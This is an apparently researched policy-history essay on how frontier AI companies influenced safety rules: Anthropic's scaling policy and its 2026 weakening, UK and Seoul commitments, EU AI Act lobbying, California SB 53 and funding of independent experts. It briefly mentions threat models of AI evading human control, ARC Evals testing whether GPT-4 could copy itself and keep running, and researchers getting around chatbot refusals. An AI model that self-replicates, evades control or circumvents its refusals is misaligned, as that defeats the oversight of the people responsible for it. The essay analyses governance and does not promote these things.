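Anthropic's policy staff did some of their persuading in writing. The company answered Donelan's request in a letter dated October 5 and later published the contents as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. In the section on scaling, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. It called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. The response is one of the few surviving examples from 2023 of a company's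 written technical advice to a government. It both explained Anthropic's policy and promoted it, and Anthropic would have lost less by keeping its rules if all its competitors had adopted them too.

### The British version

On October 27, 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published its own guide to good safety policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Six of its nine sections cover subjects from the White House commitments of July 2023, such as red teaming and security for model weights. The other three cover responsible capability scaling, which comes first in the guide, preventing misuse, and checking training data.

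That section follows the same steps as Anthropic's policy. Companies would set risk thresholds, commit in advance to safeguards at each one, test early enough to avoid overshooting a threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The wording is general enough that officials could have taken it from ARC Evals as easily as from Anthropic.

On some points, British officials asked for more than Anthropic had promised. They wanted companies to set thresholds in consultation with governments and other outsiders, and to define them clearly enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Companies would tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it, once safeguards were in place. Anthropic had promised to publish its test results where possible, but not to notify any government when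 a model failed a test.

The British paper was much weaker in another respect, because nobody had to follow it. It describes itself as a "potential menu" for a handful of companies and says they are best placed to decide which parts apply to them, whereas Anthropic had written "we commit" in its policy.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published policies that day. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, "several" companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. That was generous, because only Anthropic had published a full policy of this kind by then. OpenAI released its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan telling the House of Commons in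 November that publication would produce "a race to the top". The two later policies give her claim some support, although both companies may have been planning them anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to write policies of this kind. The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, as well as American companies. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

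Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

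Britain's guide had listed the pause as one option among several. In Seoul, 16 companies publicly promised it, including several that had shown little interest in the idea. That was a gain, but the Seoul text weakened other parts of the British guide. The duty to tell a government when a model crosses a threshold became a general promise to share more detailed information with trusted bodies "as appropriate". Britain had recommended outside checks, but the companies in Seoul promised only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

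The companies also kept the right to choose the thresholds. Governments could offer input, but a company that wanted an easy policy could still keep its promise by picking thresholds that its models were unlikely to reach for years.

### From promise to law

The European Union took the idea further in its AI Act, which places duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) resembles Anthropic's policy. A company that signs the Code has to write a framework that sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires, test its models throughout development, and estimate when they will reach the next tier.

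The European Commission appointed independent experts from outside the companies to write the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. One vice-chair was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the British technology department's only frontier AI researcher in June 2023. He may not have brought the idea with him, since everyone in the field knew it by 2025, but he was one of a small number of people who worked on several of these texts.

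The Code is stricter than the earlier texts. Companies must assess a fixed list of risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, as well as any others they identify. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of any update, within five business days of confirming it. If a company finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may go ahead only once the risks are acceptable. This keeps the conditional pause. The company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it now has to justify them to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, though the underlying legal duties also apply to companies that refuse.

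Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. The legislature openly modeled the law on developers' own policies. Its findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

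SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can seek civil penalties if they don't. Companies had no such legal duty to follow Anthropic's 2023 policy or the Seoul commitments. SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

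The law's definition of catastrophe is also far broader than Anthropic's original one. It covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the model only has to contribute materially to the harm. Anthropic had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them when deciding whether to release a model. These provisions do not require a company to pause or to promise that it will, but a company whose framework includes such a promise would have to keep it.

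| Text | Who sets the thresholds | If safeguards are not ready | What a government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | The company | Pause training or delay release | Nothing routine |
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | The company, after consultation | Prepare to pause (suggested) | Notice when a model reaches a threshold and before release (suggested) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | More detail than the public, "as appropriate" |
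| EU Code, July 2025 | The company, which must justify them | Add safeguards and reassess before going ahead | The full framework and reports on how the company applied it |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The company | Whatever its framework says | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use |

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53, including the removal of this prohibition. The act still sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days under SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53,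 it covers only large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong

People who worried about AI catastrophe disagreed sharply about these policies from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a page on the web forum LessWrong, lists two of the main essays. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, wrote "RSPs are pauses done right", and a critic replied with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

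METR argued in 2023 that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support these policies. Someone who expects disaster and someone who thinks the fears are overblown will disagree about whether to pause today, but they might both agree to pause if a model passes a particular test. METR also argued that voluntary policies could serve as practice for regulation. Companies would find out which tests work, and regulators could later borrow the methods and hire the people. That prediction has held up fairly well, since European and Californian officials did borrow from the companies' frameworks.

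METR acknowledged that the tests were the weak point. A conditional pause never starts if a test misses the danger, and the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risk was very new. Nobody could be sure that a test would detect a dangerous model without constantly raising false alarms.

*What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* summarizes two further objections from critics, that the policies relieved the pressure for regulation and that they shifted the burden of proof. Under a license, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before going ahead, but under Anthropic's policy it could go ahead until its own tests found a problem. A company also has an interest in where it sets the threshold. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance and concluded that the company's thresholds probably allowed too much risk.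 It also objected that some of them were relative. Anthropic's tentative threshold for ASL-4, for instance, compared the risk of misuse with the risk that already existed without AI instead of setting a fixed limit.

On October 26, 2023, a day before the British government published its guide, ARC Evals edited its page after readers worried that it seemed to present company policies as a good substitute for law. In the new version, ARC Evals says that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that it does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

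California is the best place to look at whether company safety policies displaced stricter rules, because its legislature passed a stricter bill first. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state instead ended up with SB 53, a law built around company frameworks. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and describes its approach as "very light-touch".

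That sequence fits the critics' story, but other evidence doesn't. SB 1047 also relied on safety plans that companies would write themselves, so such plans were compatible with strict law. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. An analysis from the California Legislature lists SB 53's sponsors as three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. The companies' policies probably made a weaker law easier to write and harder to oppose, but it is less likely that they caused the stronger bill to fail.

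### What happened to the pledge

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This was the best evidence so far that the policy could change what a company did. Anthropic had not proved that the model was dangerous, but it accepted the extra cost and restrictions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

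Anthropic said in its announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that the new version reflected what it had learned from using the policy for more than two years, and that it had restructured the document to deal with practical challenges. The other reason was competition, because if Anthropic stopped while a rival with similar models and weaker safeguards carried on, the world would get the dangerous model anyway. The new document opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which suggests that Anthropic now thinks some safeguards make sense only if everyone adopts them.

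This is a serious argument, and METR had raised the same problem well before 2026. In September 2023 it suggested an exception that would let a company keep going if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed much less, since its emergency clause required something like an imminent global catastrophe, which is far less common than having a close competitor. Several companies have had models of similar strength for most of the time since 2023, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may rarely apply.

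In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Version 3.1, which took effect that April, kept the same structure. Outsiders may well learn more about the company's models from these reports than they did under the first policy, but the reports describe risks that the old pledge was supposed to stop the company from creating.

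Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy most weakens the claim that a voluntary policy can work as a conditional pause. Anthropic had more reason than any other company to keep its pledge, because it had published the first one and recommended it to governments, yet it dropped the pledge without ever having publicly invoked it to stop training a model. The critics who called these policies promissory notes were right about that. Supporters can fairly answer that METR never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and that the hope that failed was for binding rules to arrive in time to cover everyone.

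SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, but the law would not have prevented it, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic faces a stricter requirement in Europe. It signed the EU Code in 2025, so it must still find a model's risks acceptable before putting the model on the European market, whatever its competitors are doing. However, Anthropic also writes the first draft of the definition of "acceptable".

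## The EU AI Act: company advice on a law already drafted

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act was nineteen months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2023 European officials had a long draft, so the companies mostly advised them on particular clauses and often supplied replacement wording. That makes their influence easier to trace than in Washington, where senators had asked Altman what rules he would like.

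The European Commission proposes EU laws of this kind, then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each amend the proposal. All three negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. A company that loses an argument in one institution can try again in another.

### A law about uses

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act's four risk categories. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk uses, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. Limited-risk uses carry only transparency duties, and minimal-risk uses carry no specific duties.

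This scheme sorts AI by its purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020, which judged an application by its sector and intended use. The approach caused the difficulty Senator Hirono later raised with IBM, because one model can serve many purposes. GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model when the Council and Parliament were amending the draft. It could suggest a recipe, which needs no special law, or rank job applicants, which the draft treated as high-risk.

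Legislators could put the duties on the company that built a hiring tool or on the company that trained the model inside it. The toolmaker knows what the tool is for but usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The model's developer can do both but doesn't know what every customer will do with the model. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government warned European officials in a paper that applying the Act's risk-management duties to every developer of general-purpose AI would be "technically difficult and in some cases impossible."

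In May 2022 France, which chaired the Council for the first half of that year, proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. OpenAI's first recorded meeting with the Commission was a month later.

### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which TIME obtained through a freedom of information request. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes an official with direct knowledge of the contact who found it unhelpful: "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

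In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper, which it says European policymakers had requested. Like Anthropic's letter to the British government a year later, the paper explained the company's methods and argued for its interests. OpenAI asked for four changes to the draft law.

| Request | OpenAI's reason | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers that rule out high-risk uses, look for misuse and try to prevent it | The draft withdrew the exemption from developers that had reason to expect misuse, which would discourage them from looking | No such exemption; separate duties for general-purpose models |
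| Delete a clause that made systems high-risk if their text could pass as human | Rules on labeling AI content already covered deception | No such clause; labeling rules that also cover text |
| Let developers make safety updates without a new official assessment | Delay would leave known faults in place | No general exemption for safety updates, though changes planned in the original assessment don't need a new one |
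| Limit the education and employment categories to systems that affect decisions about people | Drafting a job description or a test question poses little risk | Broad categories, with an exemption for many systems that don't materially influence decisions |

OpenAI rightly objected to how the Council's draft treated misuse. A developer could avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, but it lost this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused." A developer that studied misuse carefully would therefore have been worse off than one that didn't study it. OpenAI proposed rewarding careful developers instead, by requiring periodic assessments of misuse and "reasonable mitigation measures." But developers would have carried out the assessments themselves, and the proposed wording included no outside check. Daniel Leufer of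 the digital rights group Access Now, who read the white paper for TIME, summarized it as "trust us to self-regulate."

The paper also gave officials useful information about how OpenAI controlled its product. Customers reached GPT-3 through the company's own servers, so OpenAI could review who signed up and cut off abusers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't do this. OpenAI would therefore have qualified for its proposed exemption more easily than an open-weight rival, although the paper didn't mention that.

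OpenAI illustrated safety updates with the example of hate speech, where new slurs and targets appear quickly and a developer may need to adjust its model within days. It accepted that a developer should undo an update that turned out to cause harm. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the assessments might not apply to it, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems to other companies.

OpenAI stayed in contact with EU officials after releasing ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, it demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to Commission officials and told them it could instruct the AI to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had already shown ways around such refusals. In May, a few days after asking the US Senate for AI licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could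 not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

### Whether the white paper changed the law

Perrigo reports that in several cases OpenAI proposed amendments that later appeared in the Act. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told him that on the clause about human-sounding text, "They got what they asked for." They were discussing the Parliament's position of June 2023, which still had to go through the trilogues. The final Act also leaves out that clause.

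Officials would still have heard most of OpenAI's case if the company had sent nothing, because many others were asking too. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022), a joint statement by ten industry associations, urged legislators in September to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act. Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, had criticized one of the Council's proposals on general-purpose AI the month before.

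The order of events also counts against a simple account of OpenAI's influence. In December 2022, three months after receiving the white paper, the Council adopted a text that kept the misuse clause OpenAI wanted to replace. In March 2023, the Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further and proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. This was close to the idea OpenAI had opposed in September 2022. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk.

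The Parliament dropped the proposal that spring and created a separate category for "foundation models", with lighter duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the change to industry pressure. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI in March, including four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and seven with the American Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. If OpenAI did persuade the Parliament, it was probably in these meetings, since it had addressed the white paper to other institutions.

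The exemption for minor uses in education and employment is the closest match to what OpenAI asked for. Leufer said that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", and the company had given unusually specific examples. But other firms also wanted narrower high-risk categories. Uber complained that the draft covered every AI system used in employment. The white paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted and of its access to officials, but weaker evidence that its arguments decided the outcome.

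### Counting the Commission's meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations (86.6%, which the group rounds down to 86%), 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their advisers, nearly as many as all civil society groups together.

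The group published this count in November, so it covers only part of the year. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later gave a figure of 78% for 2023 without saying how many meetings it had counted. The extra weeks could explain the drop from 87%, but only if fewer than half of the late-year meetings were with industry. The group may also have reclassified some earlier meetings. The 78% figure may be closer to the truth for the full year, but the 87% figure is easier to assess because the group gave both the number of industry meetings and the total.

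Corporate Europe Observatory explains its method in detail only for a separate count of the Parliament's meetings. It used records collected on October 12, 2023, marked a meeting as about AI if its title or a related field mentioned the subject in any language, and classified the lobbyists using public information. It found that 185 of 277 meetings, or 67%, were with industry. It presumably classified the Commission's meetings in a similar way.

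The Commission count covers only senior officials, so it also leaves out the people who did most of the detailed work on the Act. Kergueno (2025) reports in *New data, more corporate access* that Transparency International's database of Commission lobby meetings began to include management-level staff only in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory knew of this gap, and in May 2023 its researcher Bram Vranken asked the Commission for all correspondence on the Act between outside organizations and three of its digital policy units (Vranken 2023, *Meetings on the AI Act*). Technical briefings were more likely to take place in those units than in a commissioner's office.

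Even with these limits, it is striking that only one of the 97 meetings was with academics. The Commission has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, so it did not rely entirely on outsiders for expertise. But its most senior officials heard about AI overwhelmingly from businesses, and they seem to have met independent researchers much less often than the organizers of the US Senate's forum on extreme risks.

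### The companies turn to national governments

After the Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, the large companies sent detailed proposals to the national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of these papers from the Swedish government. Google wanted the rules to apply only to the most capable models, and only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts, whom the Parliament wanted to involve in checking models. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles, formatted like the negotiators' working document. Officials would have found that format convenient, and few civil society groups could have afforded to produce such a table.

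By October the negotiators were discussing a special tier of duties, including outside audits, for "very capable" models. The press reported this on October 17, but a Microsoft paper dated October 13 had already argued for focusing on the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That may well be true, but Google had asked for a similar focus in early September, so Microsoft's proposal alone is weak evidence for it. Google then opposed the new tier, arguing that it was like regulating how a carmaker builds a car instead of crash-testing the result.

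Then France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that November, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for some weeks it was unclear whether the Act would pass before the European elections.

### Mistral and Cédric O

Many people blamed or credited Mistral AI, a Paris company that was building models to compete with OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry that he and two colleagues founded it on April 28, 2023, with about fifteen other people, mostly researchers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). It raised €105 million four weeks later. Within about two months of its founding, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the Act.

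One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The inquiry's chairman said O was a co-founder and shareholder from April 2023, through his consulting firm, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). As a minister, O had said Europe needed more AI regulation. In 2023 he helped start an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the Parliament's text, and wrote that its rules on foundation models would in effect prevent European language models from emerging.

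France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group reports that French senators criticized his conflict of interest, but it doesn't cite a finding that he broke the rule. He and Mensch also sat on a French government committee on generative AI with representatives of Google and Meta.

Aleph Alpha was a similar company in Germany. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August 2023, and the firm met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. The company said in its lobbying papers that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the models, and the German government adopted the same position.

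France's change of position is the best evidence that Mistral mattered, but it looks more like industrial policy than dependence on technical advice. France proposed covering general-purpose AI when it chaired the Council in 2022, and by late 2023, when it had a promising developer of its own, it was resisting binding duties. The 2022 text may not have been what France wanted for itself, because the chair is supposed to broker a compromise. French and German ministers also had their own reasons to want a national champion, and they didn't need Mistral to explain language models to them to want one.

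It also fits poorly with Stigler's account of regulation, in which established firms seek rules that keep newcomers out. In Europe the newcomers fought the rules hardest at the end, though Google and Microsoft also wanted them weakened. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats a journalist's report that the larger companies' lobbying faded late in the talks because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating the deal while it lobbied. The overlap weakens Mistral's claim to be defending European independence, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed the campaign. Mistral had plenty to gain from lighter rules even without the deal.

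### The case for duties on developers

Independent groups had been making the opposite case since before ChatGPT's release. In May 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The institute, a nonprofit that later organized the open letter calling for a pause in training, cited a warning from the Dutch organization ALLAI that excluding these systems could stifle innovation. The concern was that small European companies building on someone else's model would be responsible for faults they could neither see nor fix.

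In April 2023 a group of AI researchers and policy experts urged the EU to treat general-purpose AI as a serious risk (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). They argued that developers make important choices about data and design long before they have a customer, so a law that covers only the final application applies too late. They also said developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. OpenAI had wanted to keep a very similar exemption.

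A Stanford study compared leading developers' practices with the Parliament's proposed requirements. It gave legislators evidence that the companies rarely released adequate information about their data, computation and deployment. Supporters of the Act could use this to argue that voluntary disclosure had failed, and companies could use it to argue that the requirements were burdensome.

These groups also got some of what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute had recommended that the Act's definition of general-purpose AI include foundation models and generative AI. Gstrein and colleagues note that the final text uses one general-purpose category instead of separate ones. As with OpenAI's matches, this doesn't prove influence.

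### What the final Act required

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025.

The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

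The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, though it can argue that its model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation and adjust the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by red teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covers Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that companies pressed the Commission to weaken the Code of Practice that accompanies these duties.

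Corporate Europe Observatory called the Act a major victory for the large developers and said lobbying had removed most of the Parliament's binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights. Mensch said the result was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis also said he was satisfied. The Parliament had wanted all developers of foundation models to assess risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, but the final Act requires such an assessment only for systemic-risk models. It also lets developers do the testing themselves, much as Microsoft had asked.

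But the companies lost on several points. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training data, and the Act requires a public summary of the data, although it need not list every work. American officials had left training data out of the commitments the same companies made to the White House. Google and Microsoft had also wanted text exempted from the transparency rules, but the Act covers it. The Act is binding law, although France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct.

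The Act also covers information that officials could not get about GPT-4. A developer must keep documentation for the Commission that includes the model's size, the computation used to train it and its energy consumption.

### What the Commission can now check

The Commission set up an AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose models. It planned a staff of more than 140, including technologists, lawyers and economists, only some of whom work on the safety of the most capable models. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who are not allowed to work for AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. This gives independent researchers a channel to the Commission that they lacked in 2023.

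The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can send a developer a binding request for documents and information, and fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and have its own staff or outside experts test it. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

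Britain, which hired testers first, still has no such powers, while the EU started later on building a team that could use them.

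## Independent experts: who they were, who paid them and what they could see

In 2023, officials who wanted advice on frontier AI from outside the companies developing it could turn to many university researchers and to several policy institutes that worked on the subject full time. But hardly any of these experts had tested a model before its release. Many of those who specialized in frontier AI also depended on one funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization whose money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

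### The alternatives

| Source of advice | What it knew best | Access to unreleased models in 2023 | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | How models work, and how released systems treat people | A few, as invited red teamers | Universities, public grants and companies |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Policy for advanced AI, including controls on computing power | None known | Open Philanthropy and other donors |
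| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University | National security, computer chips, China | None known | Almost entirely Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Defense and biological threats | None known | Mostly the US government, plus $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring |
| AI Now Institute | Corporate power, workers, surveillance | None known | Foundations |
| Data & Society | Technology's effects on people's lives | None known | Foundations, after a founding gift from Microsoft |
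| ARC Evals (now METR) | Tests for dangerous abilities | GPT-4 and Claude, by invitation | Donations |
| Horizon Institute fellows in Congress and agencies | Varied by fellow | None in that role | Open Philanthropy, through Horizon |

ARC Evals came closest to being an independent tester, but OpenAI limited what it could do. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the testers had early versions of the model, which OpenAI changed before launch, and they could not retrain it to see whether that would bring out more dangerous behavior. They found that GPT-4 could not copy itself and keep running without help, but this result was preliminary and did not cover the launched version.

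The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford University in 2021 to become a separate nonprofit, knew more about policy than about testing. According to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), it spent $3.9 million in 2023, about half of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2024. It wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the technology department. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was about to promise enough to cover most of its costs for two more years, though GovAI said it wanted a wider range of donors.

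Staff moved easily between GovAI and the organizations it studied. Two left for Anthropic in this period, one as chief of staff to the company's president. Lennart Heim, GovAI's specialist on computing power, went to RAND. Former short-term fellows took jobs at the UK's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at AI Now, which was much more critical of the industry.

CSET had an unusual view of OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of CSET's directors, sat on the company's board until November 2023. Her vote to remove Altman as chief executive suggests that she wasn't acting out of loyalty to management, though her board seat could be seen as compromising her independence.

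### The joint paper

Outside experts and company staff did not always advise separately. In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out a plan for regulating the most capable models. The paper has 24 authors, who gave these affiliations:

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 |
| A university, with a post or contract at OpenAI as well | 2 |
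| Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller developer | 1 |
| GovAI, in most cases alongside another post | 4 |
| Other think tanks and nonprofits | 5 |
| Universities, without a listed company tie | 4 |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | 2 |

A quarter of the authors were employees of frontier companies. The share rises to a third if you include Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto professor who also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, who did the work as an OpenAI contractor. This count probably understates the companies' part. A note credits three people with significant contributions, including writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. The third, Markus Anderljung, worked at GovAI. No one from Anthropic was an author, though the acknowledgments thank Jack Clark, along with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.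 The authors did not all endorse every claim, and they did not speak for their employers.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI as very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The definition used the word "could" because many of the paper's proposed precautions would apply before anyone knew what a model could do. It excluded narrow systems, however dangerous, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules. The paper did not count any model already on the market as frontier AI, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify. It acknowledged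 that the definition was too imprecise for a law, and suggested training computation as a first way to identify the models covered.

Most people used "frontier AI" to mean the best models of the day. The paper's definition also includes a judgment about which dangers count, and it leaves out those posed by a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. The paper also called on governments to urgently address the risks of existing systems, but a government that organized its work around the term would naturally start with the dangers the definition covers.

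Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating these models before anyone puts them to a particular use. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, a developer can't reliably stop misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Meta, for example, gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online for anyone to download.

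The proposed remedy had three parts. Companies, academics and civil society would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Developers would register and report on their work so that a regulator could see what they were building, and audits and whistleblower protection might be added. Governments would also need a way to make developers comply. The options included voluntary certification, public naming, fines, and a license for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. The authors said self-regulation would not be enough, but they thought licensing was probably justified only for the riskiest activities, when there was enough evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate.

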